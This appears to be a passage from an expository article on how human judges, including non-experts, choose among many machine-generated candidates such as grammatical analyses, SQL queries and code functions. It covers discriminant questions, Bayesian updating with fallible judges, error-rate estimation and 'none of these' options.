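The number of questions grows so slowly that a judge can choose among an enormous number of candidates. For a trillion candidates, log2(*n*) is about 40. Earlier tools had to list the analyses first, and often kept only the few hundred that the parser ranked highest. In *Full Forest Treebanking*, Packard (2015) presents a method that uses a compact representation instead of a list, which lets a judge select from trillions of analyses. Packard reports no significant loss of speed compared with the earlier tools.

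### Answers that outlast the candidates

A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical analyses, and most treebanks are fixed once finished. In *The LinGO Redwoods Treebank*, Oepen, Toutanova and colleagues used discriminants to build one that could change. They began in 2001 by analysing transcribed conversations about appointments and travel with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists had written by hand.

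By June 2002, the grammar offered at least one analysis for 6,740 sentences in the collection. The project had settled on exactly one analysis for 5,312 of them, rejected every analysis for 608 and left more than one standing for 231. The other 589, most of them extremely ambiguous, had not yet been judged. A second-year undergraduate in linguistics finished the first round in less than ten weeks. Oepen and Lønning report in *Discriminant-Based MRS Banking* that the student judged about 2,000 sentences a week after three to four weeks of training.

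The project stored every answer as well as the final choice. This helps because linguists keep revising the grammar, which can change the list of analyses. If the new list has a different analysis 37, or none, a record that somebody chose analysis 37 is useless, but an answer such as "'on Friday' belongs with 'flight'" still applies. Software can apply the old answers to the new list and ask the judge only about whatever remains open. As Michael (2023) explains in *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory*, these answers restrict the possible analyses in a way that does not depend on the grammar. They can also be used to test a revised grammar, since something has gone wrong if no new analysis fits them.

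Carter had designed the TreeBanker in the same way, with a database that held only properties, not whole analyses. Oepen and colleagues caution that old answers will not always be enough, because a revised grammar can introduce ambiguities that nobody has been asked about. Even so, the stored answers show which features of a candidate the judge accepted or rejected, which an ordinary comparison does not.

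### Which question to show first

The number of decisions doesn't measure all of the judge's work, because the judge also has to find the right questions. Tanaka and colleagues' judges saw an average of 27.5 discriminants per sentence but needed to decide only 2.6 before accepting or rejecting the result. When Zhang and Kordoni analysed *Wall Street Journal* articles, their software kept up to 500 analyses per sentence, which produced about 100 discriminants on average. Scanning such a list was slow and distracting.

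Zhang and Kordoni therefore trained a model to move the most useful questions to the top. They used records of two graduate students' earlier work on about 6,000 sentences each. Of roughly 600,000 discriminants in each student's records, the student had decided about 6% by hand, or six per sentence, and the software had inferred the rest. The model learned to tell these two groups apart. It gives each discriminant *d* a score *s*, and calculates the probability that a judge will choose to answer it:

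P(d) = e^(s_d) / (sum of e^(s) over all the discriminants on the list)

With only two discriminants, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. The score is a weighted sum of simple features, such as whether the question concerns a word or a grammar rule, how much of the sentence it covers, and what share of the remaining analyses has the property.

The two students then judged sentences from a set of 700 that other researchers had selected for testing parsers. The set contained many difficult constructions. The students worked in one-hour sessions without knowing which ranking was in use. The ordinary ranking put questions about longer phrases first. The agreement figures are adjusted for chance agreement.

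| Ranking of the questions | Sentences per hour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| By length of phrase | 61.9 | 0.540 |
| Model trained on the judge's own records | 96.1 | 0.580 |
| Model trained on the other judge's records | 94.6 | 0.557 |
| Model trained on both | 95.0 | 0.554 |

The judge's own model cut the average time per sentence from 58 to 37 seconds. The other two models did almost as well, so most of the gain did not come from fitting one person's habits. The students said they usually found an easy question among the top three.

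The rise in agreement is small and, with only two judges, may be due to chance, but it suggests that working faster did not make the judges less consistent. Zhang and Kordoni had no gold standard for these sentences, so they could not tell whether the judges' accuracy had changed. The judges also worked under time pressure and were not encouraged to go back and correct earlier sentences.

The model predicts which questions people like to answer, and these are not always the ones that split the list most evenly. Chowdhury and colleagues describe how judges start with the decisions they are surest of and put off the hard ones, many of which the software can then infer. This is sensible even if the easy questions split the list less evenly. A question that splits the candidates evenly provides only 0.28 bits if the judge answers correctly 80% of the time, while a question about a property that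 one candidate in ten has provides 0.47 bits if the judge is always right. Certainty also matters because a single wrong answer can remove the correct analysis from the list.

Zhang and Kordoni chose not to also train the model to predict the answers, because they feared that judges would get into the habit of trusting the predictions, which would make the human work pointless. Changing the order of the questions is safer because the judge still has to supply every answer.

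Other projects filled in some answers beforehand. In air-travel queries, a phrase such as "to New York" practically never belongs with "show", so Carter set the TreeBanker to reject that link before the judge saw the sentence. Tanaka and colleagues used the parts of speech that their dictionary already listed for each word. The definition of "curtain", for instance, contains the word *aru*, which can mean "a certain" or "have". The dictionary's label indicated "a certain", which reduced the six possible analyses to two. Judges could overrule any answer the software had filled in.

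In the sets of sentences that Tanaka and colleagues compared, these prepared answers reduced the average number of decisions from 2.63 to 2.11 and the time per sentence from 83 to 70 seconds. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure how often judges missed a wrong prepared answer, so they did not resolve Zhang and Kordoni's objection. The risk is probably lower when the answers come from a few cautious rules, as they did here, than when a model offers one for every question.

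### Questions for people without training

Carter's non-expert user was "linguistically aware", and the Redwoods student had studied linguistics and trained for several weeks. Tanaka and colleagues instead hired three people with no linguistic training, although all had scored highly on a test of Japanese. They judged about 50 sentences an hour. On average, a pair of them chose the same analysis for 65.4% of the sentences, while random choices would have matched less than 7% of the time. They did this even though the software labelled the discriminants with the names of grammar rules, such as "hd-specifier".

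Questions about meaning might be easier still. Oepen and Lønning developed discriminants based on meaning for a system that translated Norwegian tourist information. In a sentence that recommends "en tur" around the sources of a waterway, "en" can mean "a" or "one", and "around" can describe either the hike or the act of recommending it. A judge can settle both points by considering what the writer meant. Oepen and Lønning expected non-experts to find such questions as easy as grammatical ones, but had not yet tested this.

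In 2016, Luheng He, Julian Michael, Mike Lewis and Luke Zettlemoyer tried an approach they called human-in-the-loop parsing, in which crowd workers answered plain-English questions. Their software compared a parser's highest-ranked analyses of a sentence and turned each difference in which words belonged together into a multiple-choice question. For example, the question "What would something eat?" was used to find out what the verb "eat" applied to, and a worker could choose "the pizza". The parser then analysed the sentence again, using the workers' answers as constraints.

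Looking back on the project, Michael reports "only a small improvement" in the parser's performance on a standard collection of English sentences. He sees a mismatch between grammar and meaning as a central difficulty. One of the sentences begins "Kalipharma is a New Jersey-based pharmaceuticals concern that sells products". Asked "What sells something?", every worker chose "Kalipharma". The answer is true, but the correct analysis links "sells" to "concern", the word that the relative clause describes. The software therefore counted the workers' answer as evidence for the wrong grammatical structure.

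The workers had understood the sentence and named the company in the most natural way, but the software treated each question as corresponding to exactly one grammatical link. Adding more workers would not have helped, because the existing ones already agreed unanimously. Discriminants with technical labels avoid this confusion, but only for judges who have learned what the labels mean.

Michael and his colleagues next tried the opposite approach and let crowd workers write their own questions about a sentence. The workers' questions, such as "What is Pierre's last name?", captured a wide range of relationships. But it took many workers per sentence to capture most of the relationships in it, and the results were hard to use in other software.

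In a later project, workers wrote questions about each verb, such as "What was being diverted?", but an autocomplete tool limited them to a small set of English question patterns. Other workers then checked the questions and answers. The resulting annotations covered more than 64,000 sentences and were thorough and consistent enough to train a model to write and answer such questions. Michael concludes that the format should limit what people can say enough to make the results complete, while keeping the questions natural for the people who answer them.

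## Choosing between programs the judge cannot read

When the candidates are computer programs, a judge doesn't have to read them. Software can run every candidate on the same input, and the judge can say which result is right. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a method that uses this idea to let people with no programming experience choose among database queries.

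The queries were in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Text-to-SQL systems translate English into SQL. To train or test one, developers need English requests paired with correct queries. Database experts usually write those queries by hand.

Even experts can find it hard to tell by reading which of two queries is right. One request in the study asks for the first names of students who have both cats and dogs. A faulty candidate lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and returns every name on both lists. This gives the right result on many databases, but it fails if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, because "Alice" is on both lists although neither student has both pets. A judge who sees a small table with these two students can tell that Alice doesn't belong in the answer. That judgment counts against the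 faulty query, even though the judge has never seen the query. The table serves as a discriminant, but the judge only has to understand the request and read the table.

### Finding a table that separates the candidates

The candidates came from Codex, a language model for code that OpenAI released in 2021. For each request, Zhong and colleagues built 200 prompts, each describing the database and giving up to eight examples of requests with correct queries. Codex wrote 20 queries per prompt, or 4,000 in total. The software discarded queries that would not run and grouped those that gave identical results on 1,000 random databases. The 16 largest groups became the candidates. Each group's share of the sample served as its prior probability, the estimated chance that it is correct before a judge has answered anything.

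The software then looks for a database that is small enough to check by eye and on which likely candidates give different results. It generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one and repeatedly deletes a random 5% of the records. If a deletion makes the database less informative, the software tries up to 20 different deletions and uses the best one. It then picks the most informative database with at most 30 records, choosing the smaller one if two are equally informative.

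Random data can confuse people. A table that puts the United States in Asia is distracting, so the software copies values from a real sample database where it can. Asking for the youngest person in a table that lists only one person seems like a trick question, so the software also favours tables on which leaving out part of a query, such as the step that finds the youngest person, would change the result.

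To measure how informative a database is, APEL uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If candidate *s* has probability *p(s)*, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ p(s)·log2 p(s)

The sum covers all the candidates. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain to be right, and it is highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of showing database *i* is the average reduction in entropy:

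IG(i) = H(p now) − average of H(p after the answer)

The average weights each possible answer by the software's estimate of how likely the judge is to give it. If all the candidates return the same result on a database, the gain is zero.

A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of input matters. Its candidates were regular expressions, patterns that describe which pieces of text a program should accept. GPT-4 supplied up to ten candidates per request. Its first choice was right 64% of the time, and the set included a correct candidate 77% of the time. A simulated judge, which was always right, said whether a text should be accepted. Three questions about the most informative texts raised accuracy to 77%, the maximum possible with those candidates. When texts were chosen only because the leading candidate accepted them, accuracy reached 68%. The informative texts were also shorter,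 averaging 5 characters instead of 12.

### Updating on an answer that may be wrong

After the judge answers, APEL uses Bayes' theorem to lower the probability of every candidate that gave a different result. If it eliminated those candidates, one mistake by the judge would permanently remove the correct query. APEL multiplies each candidate's old probability by the chance that the judge would have given this answer if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

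This calculation needs an estimate of how often judges make mistakes. At first, Zhong and colleagues assumed that a judge knows the right answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of the *k* options at random. The judge therefore picks the right option with probability 0.7 + 0.3/*k* and each wrong one with probability 0.3/*k*.

Suppose three candidates have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Question 1 offers candidate 1's output, an output that candidates 2 and 3 share, and "none of the above". The judge picks the shared output. The probability of this answer is 0.8 if candidate 2 or 3 is correct and 0.1 if candidate 1 is correct. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each product by 0.45 gives the new probabilities.

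Question 2 uses a database on which all three outputs differ, so the judge has four options, including "none of the above". The judge picks candidate 2's output.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of the judge's answer to question 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability after question 1 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Chance of the judge's answer to question 2 | 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.075 |
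| Probability after question 2 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Candidate 2 now has a probability above 0.9, so APEL stops asking this judge about the request. It also stops after three questions, or earlier if it cannot find another useful database.

If the judge had picked candidate 1's output in question 2, candidate 1's probability would have recovered from 0.11 to 0.56. Answering "none of the above" to either question would have left the probabilities unchanged, because that answer is equally unlikely whichever of the three candidates is correct.

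The example also shows that a question is less informative when the judge can make mistakes. The entropy at the start is 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of question 1 is 0.45 bits, but it would be a full bit if the judge were always right. Question 2 uses a database that separates all three candidates, and its expected gain would be 0.67 bits if it were asked first. APEL would therefore start with question 2 if it had already found that database.

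After collecting all the answers, Zhong and colleagues replaced the assumed 0.7 with estimates for each judge and each subject area, without using a gold standard. Judges whose answers tended to agree with other judges and with Codex's more likely candidates got lower estimated error rates, so their answers counted for more.

### What eleven students achieved

The human study used 240 requests from Spider, a collection of English requests for which database experts had written SQL queries. The judges were 11 university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL. They watched a 12-minute video and then judged as many batches of 30 requests as they liked. On average, 2.5 students judged each request, and each student answered 1.84 questions about it. The databases they saw had about eight records.

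The students answered 72% of the questions correctly. After APEL combined their answers, its top candidate was correct for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The original experts had also been right 75% of the time. A correct candidate was available for 88% of requests, and APEL found it in about 85% of those cases.

| Percentage correct | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
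|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| With one randomly chosen student | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| With all students combined | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Original experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Coverage | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The experts and students had equal totals, but the experts were ten percentage points ahead on easy requests and the students were ten points ahead on hard ones. On extra hard requests, coverage was much lower, and combining several students' answers was no better than using one student's.

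The row for one student comes from a simpler version of the method, which eliminates every candidate that conflicts with an answer. On easy requests, this version did slightly worse than keeping Codex's first choice. If a model is already right most of the time, a judge who often makes mistakes can make the results worse unless the method allows for those mistakes.

A simulation suggests that the students' mistakes, rather than a lack of good questions, caused most of the gap between 75% and the 88% coverage. With a simulated judge who always agreed with Spider's original labels, APEL reached 91% on a larger set of requests, where coverage was 94%. It needed only 10 database records in total per request. Spider's own sample databases averaged 33,295 records, and even a judge who read them without error would have reached only 86%.

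Each batch of 30 requests took a student one to two hours and paid 15 dollars, plus a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars for high accuracy. The students completed 20 batches for a total of 300 to 500 dollars and 20 to 40 hours, or 1.25 to 2.08 dollars and 5 to 10 minutes of work per request. These figures leave out the researchers' time, the cost of running Codex and about 100 hours of processor time for preparing the databases. The bonuses also depended on a gold standard, which a developer collecting new labels would not have.

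Some students found the work boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again. A few questions required tiring arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others were ambiguous, such as a request to count Kyle's friends when the table had two students named Kyle.

### How good were the experts?

Zhong and colleagues used APEL itself to make their gold standard. Two of them answered its questions for all 240 requests, settled their disagreements by discussion and compared the results with Spider's queries. They changed a query only when they thought their own answer was strictly better, and recorded the reason for each change. They changed 61 of the 240, so the experts' score is 75%. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

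Many of the mistakes were subtle. For "Who is the youngest person?", the original query returns only one name even if two people are tied. Another query, which should count each singer's concerts, leaves out singers who have given none. Spider's creators had favoured short, plausible queries because the systems of the time were weak, so some corrections apply a stricter standard than the experts did.

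The students' answers and the gold standard both came from looking at small databases generated by the same software. If a database was misleading, or no database exposed a particular error, the students and researchers could have made the same mistake. The comparison with experts would be more convincing if other experts had checked the queries without APEL.

Later work partly addresses this concern. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has several language models write a query for each request and looks for signs that Spider's query is wrong, including results that differ from the models'. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues estimate that 27% of the queries in Spider's development set, from which the 240 requests came, are wrong. This is close to the 25% that Zhong and colleagues found, which makes the earlier overall error rate plausible but doesn't confirm the individual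 corrections or the students' score.

The study also didn't test whether the students were cheaper than experts, or whether training on the queries they selected would improve Codex. The experts had worked without a model's suggestions, so a fairer comparison would give experts the same candidates. The students didn't replace experts entirely either, because the examples in Codex's prompts were queries that experts had written for the same databases.

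### Newer models and unreliable labels

Codex's 59% is weak evidence of how well current systems perform. Researchers now use harder tests, such as BIRD and *Spider 2.0*, whose databases come from real business applications and often have more than 1,000 columns. Google reports that its Gemini-SQL2 scores 80% on BIRD, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. BIRD's published figure for human performance is 93%. On a version of Spider 2.0 with 547 problems, the top score on XLANG Lab's leaderboard is 90%.

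These scores are only as reliable as the experts' labels. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts review labels with the help of an AI system. They found problems in 53% of 498 BIRD examples and 63% of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public answers. In one example, an expert had treated "grades 1 through 12" as the same as "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The percentages are high partly because Jin and Zhu counted ambiguous requests as well as wrong queries. The Spider 2.0 team has updated its answers since the version they examined, so the 63% doesn't apply directly to the latest scores.

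Zhou and colleagues found errors in 68 of 200 random BIRD examples (34%). BIRD's team did an expert review in November 2025, but 47 of those 68 errors remained. Matching the original experts, as APEL's students did, is therefore a less demanding standard than it sounds.

Correcting the labels can also change which system looks best. When Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples, CHESS, one of 16 systems, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In six of the 100 examples, they also had to change the database, because a wrong query gave the same result as the right one. One request was for the slowest lap in a motor race. The database stored lap times as text, so a query that sorted them alphabetically would put an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one. Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over 11 minutes to expose the error, much as APEL would have done.

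A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a judge to correct, and some of the remaining difficulties come from the requests. *BIRD-INTERACT* argues that most real database work takes several exchanges with the user, partly because requests are ambiguous. APEL's students had to guess what someone else had meant by a request, while the person who wrote it could simply say what they meant.

### Asking programmers about tests

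*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) presents TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers questions about the code they have requested. It is designed for functions, which are short programs that turn an input into an output. A language model writes many candidate functions and many tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs the tests on all the candidates, then shows the programmer a test and asks whether it is correct.

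For example, a programmer asks for a function that accepts sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. It isn't clear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, and some candidates accept it while others don't. If the programmer says no, TiCoder removes every candidate that accepts "aa_bb_cc". The programmer can also answer "undefined", such as when a test takes the square root of a negative number, and TiCoder removes nothing. Tests that the programmer approves stay with the code and can catch errors in later versions.

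TiCoder prefers tests that split the candidates evenly. For each test, it divides the smaller of the passing and failing groups by the larger, then asks the user about the test with the highest ratio. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can fail, using a test that runs a function on an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gave this test the highest ratio. But the intended function divides by zero on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and the question removed no candidates.

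In simulations where a correct program answered the questions, most of the benefit came from the first answer. On a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4's first choice was right 67% of the time. This rose to 82% after one question and 84% after five, with coverage of 87%. Codex, which had more errors to correct, gained more from one answer, rising from 48% to 68%. Fakhoury and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit because real programmers make mistakes.

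Fifteen programmers, most of them doctoral students, also took part in a study of TiCoder. Each completed three tasks, each with five candidate functions, one of which was correct. For one task, the programmer saw all five candidates straight away. For another, TiCoder first asked whether two tests should pass. For the remaining task, it showed the inputs of two tests and asked the programmer to supply the outputs.

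| | No questions | Say whether a test should pass | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

When programmers were asked whether tests should pass, the share of tasks they judged correctly more than doubled, a statistically significant improvement. Asking them to supply outputs also improved their judgments, but not significantly. Neither kind of question made a significant difference to the time they took, but both significantly reduced the mental load they reported.

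One test shows why supplying outputs can be harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every programmer agreed that the test should pass when it already gave 0 as the output, but half of them wrote 3 when they had to supply the output themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that programmers might also have approved the test if it had displayed 3.

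Such mistakes do more harm in TiCoder than in APEL. A wrong yes or no removes every correct candidate, and later answers cannot restore them. If programmers made mistakes as often as APEL's students did, a correct function would remain after two questions only about half the time. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

The researchers had also chosen tests that each ruled out one or two of the wrong candidates, and the tasks were short exercises. In larger programs, a test may need a lot of supporting code before it can run, and the programmer may find it hard to say whether it should pass. Both methods also evaluate a program only by its results. APEL treats two queries that always return the same answer as the same candidate, even if one is much slower or impossible for the next programmer to understand.

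## Wrong answers and missing candidates

A single wrong answer can eliminate the right candidate, and a longer series of questions gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge makes 12 decisions, about the number needed to choose among 5,000 analyses of a sentence, and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

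Three judges could answer every question, with the majority deciding. A decision would then be wrong only if at least two judges were wrong, which happens 0.7% of the time. This raises the chance of getting all 12 decisions right to about 92%, but requires three times as many answers.

| Each answer is right | One judge gets all 12 right | Majority of three gets all 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 99.6% |
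| 95% | 54% | 92% |
| 90% | 28% | 71% |
| 80% | 7% | 27% |

Even with voting, a long series of answers is likely to contain a mistake when each answer is unreliable. APEL's students answered 72% of their questions correctly, and at that rate they would answer 12 in a row correctly only 2% of the time.

### Searching with a respondent who may lie

Mathematicians have studied this problem as a game. One player, the Responder, picks an object from a known list, and the other, the Questioner, tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The Responder may give a limited number of wrong answers. Alfréd Rényi described a version in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam independently proposed another in his 1976 autobiography, so it is called the Rényi-Ulam game. The wrong answers are called "lies", but the mathematics is the same for honest mistakes.

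Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, surveys the results, including his own exact solution from 1987 for at most one lie. If the number of candidates *M* is even, the Questioner needs the smallest number of questions *n* for which

M·(n + 1) ≤ 2^n

The formula comes from counting. With *n* questions, there are 2^*n* possible sequences of answers. Each candidate can produce *n* + 1 of them: one with no lie, and one for each place where the lie could fall. Two candidates must never produce the same sequence, or the Questioner couldn't tell them apart. For 5,000 candidates and 16 questions, this requires 85,000 different sequences, but only 65,536 exist. With 17 questions, it requires 90,000, and 131,072 exist. Pelc proved that 17 questions are enough, whereas 13 would be enough if every answer were true.

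The Questioner therefore needs only four extra questions to protect against one lie. Simple repetition takes far more, because asking everything twice, and a third time after the first disagreement, can take 27 questions in total. More lies require more questions. For a million candidates, the Questioner needs 20 questions with no lies, 25 with one, 29 with two and 33 with three.

The efficient strategy keeps candidates that one answer has contradicted. In *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, Osthus and Watkinson (2007) track how many candidates fit every answer so far and how many fit all but one. After a first question that splits 5,000 candidates in half, 2,500 fit the answer and 2,500 contradict it, but all 5,000 are still possible. The second question should split both groups in half. Whatever the answer, 1,250 candidates then fit both answers, 2,500 fit one, and the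 Questioner can drop the 1,250 that fit neither.

In the game, the Questioner may ask about any set of candidates, however arbitrary, but a real judge can only answer questions about properties that make sense. A useful property must divide the uncontradicted candidates evenly and also divide the contradicted ones, which by then differ systematically from the uncontradicted ones. Such properties are rare in grammars and programs.

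Restricting the questions can greatly increase the number of extra questions needed to guard against a lie. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which each question may cover only a limited number of candidates. Suppose the limit is ten out of 5,000. If every answer is no, the Questioner needs at least 500 questions to rule out all but one candidate. If one of those answers could be a lie, the Questioner has to rule out each candidate twice, which takes at least 1,000 questions. Allowing for a lie then adds 500 questions, compared with four when there is no size limit. Some restrictions are harmless, however. The Questioner can still find one number in a million with 25 questions of the form "Is the number smaller than 400,000?", because these can split an ordered list almost anywhere.

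The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. Pelc reports that no number of questions is enough to identify the correct candidate among five or more if a third or more of all answers may be wrong and the Responder can choose which ones. If the mistakes fall at random, the search can succeed at any error rate below half.

### Four ways to survive a wrong answer

Repeating questions is the simplest remedy, and a manager can do it with fewer answers by calling in the third judge only when the first two disagree. If each judge is right 95% of the time, this cuts the average for 12 decisions from 36 answers to about 25, and the chance of getting all 12 right stays at 92%. But repetition only corrects slips, because someone who has misunderstood a question will misunderstand it again.

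Pelc also studied this case, with the example of faulty equipment that always gives the same wrong result in the same test. He therefore banned repeated questions. Even with this ban, the Questioner needs no more questions when there is one lie and more than three candidates, because different questions can check the earlier answers. For a judge of translations, "Is this date in spring?" may be a better check on "Is the month April?" than asking about April again.

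The judge can also backtrack, by reading the last remaining candidate in full and returning to an earlier decision if it is wrong. Even starting again from the beginning each time would take only about 22 decisions on average at 95% accuracy, plus the final checks. This assumes that the judge always recognises a wrong candidate and that the judge's mistakes are independent from round to round. Backtracking suits grammatical analyses that a trained judge can read, but it doesn't help someone who is choosing between database queries without knowing SQL.

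A third approach, which APEL uses, lowers a candidate's probability instead of deleting it. If a judge is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, one answer against a candidate divides its odds by 19 relative to a candidate that fits. One later answer in its favour can cancel the damage. Rényi's work indicates how efficient such searches can be. If each answer is wrong at random with probability *p*, the number of questions needed for a large list of *M* candidates is roughly

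log2(M) / (1 − H(p))

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a single answer being right or wrong. For 5,000 candidates, this gives 17 questions at a 5% error rate and 44 at 20%. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so a real search would need somewhat more, and it again assumes that the questions can cover any set of candidates.

This method relies on knowing how accurate the judges are. Software that assumes a judge is 99% accurate divides the odds of any candidate the judge contradicts by 99, but if the judge is right only 80% of the time, it should divide them by 4. The fourth remedy is therefore to estimate each judge's error rate, which is possible without a gold standard.

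### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their method for patient records, where observers can make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. The method alternates between guessing the right answers and estimating how reliable each observer is. Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation, which describes a version for combining crowd workers' labels, calls these the E-step and the M-step. In practice, the calculation usually goes as follows:

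1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each judge's answers with that guess. For each possible true answer, estimate how often the judge gives each response. This is the M-step.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every question, so that reliable judges count for more. This is the E-step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

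For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer the same 800 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 430. Ana disagrees with the other two on 70 questions, Ben on 150 and Carla on 150. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that yes and no are the correct answer equally often, and that each judge's error rate is the same for both.

If the majority answer is treated as correct, Ana is right 91% of the time and the others 81%. A vote would overrule her on all 70 questions where she alone disagrees. The first recalculation gives her a 36% chance of being right on each of them. These probabilities change the accuracy estimates, which change the probabilities again. Ana's chance passes 50% by the fourth round and settles at 68%. The final accuracy estimates are 95% for Ana and 75% for each of the others. If these estimates are correct, siding with Ana on those 70 questions raises the accuracy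 of the combined answers from 92% to 95%.

Ben and Carla agree with each other on 500 questions, but each agrees with Ana on 580. This is evidence that Ana is more reliable, because if people make mistakes independently, two unreliable judges will agree more often with a reliable one than with each other. The full method also estimates each judge's error rates separately for each true answer, so it can correct for a judge who says yes too readily. Dawid and Skene describe the calculation as "slow but sure", but it reliably finds only the best fit to the judges' answers, which may not be the truth.

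### When everyone makes the same mistake

The method fails if the judges share a misunderstanding. In the earlier example of translated dates, three American judges accepted every misleading date and one British judge rejected them all. Dawid and Skene's method would start from the majority answers and estimate the Americans' accuracy at 100% and the British judge's at 50%. It would then give less weight to the British judge, who was the only one able to see the problem.

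Even a few shared mistakes limit how much voting helps. Suppose again that each judge is right 95% of the time, but that two of the five mistakes per hundred come from wording that misleads everyone. A majority of three then gets all 12 decisions right 76% of the time instead of 92%. Hiring more judges could raise this to only 78%, because the same wording would mislead them too. Rewording the question would help more, as it might have for Michael's crowd workers, who all named "Kalipharma".

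### When every candidate is wrong

Flawless answers are no help if the right candidate is missing. If *c* is coverage and *s* is the chance that the judge picks a correct candidate when there is one, then

final accuracy = c·s

For APEL, *c* was 88% and *s* about 85%, which gives its 75%.

Generating more candidates can raise *c* but lower *s*. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes a study in which 2,751 people identified what was in 1,200 images, choosing from shortlists that software had drawn from 16 labels. Except on very easy images, people were more accurate with shorter lists as long as the lists included the right label. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right label.

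Yes-or-no questions can hide the fact that the correct answer is not among the candidates. If the judge's answers always leave at least one candidate, the software will end with one even if all of them were wrong. The TreeBanker's inference rules make the problem easier to miss, because they fill in answers the judge never gave. Judges therefore need a way to reject every candidate, as the Redwoods annotators had.

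People do not always object when the right answer is missing. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people 30 simple sums with two options each. In three of the sums, both options were wrong. For example, the options for 6 + 8 were 15 and 16. The instructions said to choose A or B, but people typed their answers into a text field, so they could write "14" or "none". Hardly any of the 50 were unable to add 6 and 8, since they averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums, yet 14 of them (28%) noticed none of the three faulty ones. The paper's other counts for the faulty sums are not consistent with one another, so 28% is best read as a rough figure.

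The same problem can enter training data. Góral and colleagues sampled 50 mathematical conversations from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. In more than 40% of them, the chosen answer was wrong. In one, the task was to solve 23*z* + 3 = 10, where *z* is about 0.3, but the candidates gave 0.7 and about 2.6. The judge picked 0.7, which is closer, but the record doesn't show that both were wrong. Missing candidates don't explain every case, since another judge chose 3.16 over 3 as the square root of 9.

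### What a "none of these" option changes

Letting people choose an answer outside the shortlist can reduce accuracy. In the image study, some people had to choose from the shortlist, while others could also select "Other" and pick a label that wasn't on it. Those who had to choose from the shortlist were more accurate in all the competitive settings compared. Without a shortlist, people were right 76% of the time, and the software's first choice was right 85% of the time.

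*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains the result. When people could choose a label outside the list, they sometimes found the right one after the software had missed it. More often, they chose a wrong label even though the right one was on the list.

The balance between avoiding wrong selections and rejecting correct candidates depends on coverage. At 88% coverage, lists with a correct candidate are about seven times as common as lists without one. Suppose judges reject half of the lists without a correct candidate and mistakenly reject 5% of the lists with one. Per hundred tasks, they avoid 6 wrong selections but reject 4.4 lists that contained a correct candidate. If they mistakenly reject 10% of these lists, they still avoid 6 wrong selections but reject 8.8 lists that contained a correct candidate.

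For oversight, however, these two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. The image study counted correct labels, so an unnecessary "Other" lowered the score as much as any other wrong answer. A developer can send a task marked "none of these" to an expert, which takes some time, but a false acceptance goes into the training data as an approved answer. "None of these" therefore works better as a request for help than as a final answer. According to Góral and colleagues, the developers of the language model Llama 3 did something similar by letting judges write their own answers when the options were unsatisfactory.

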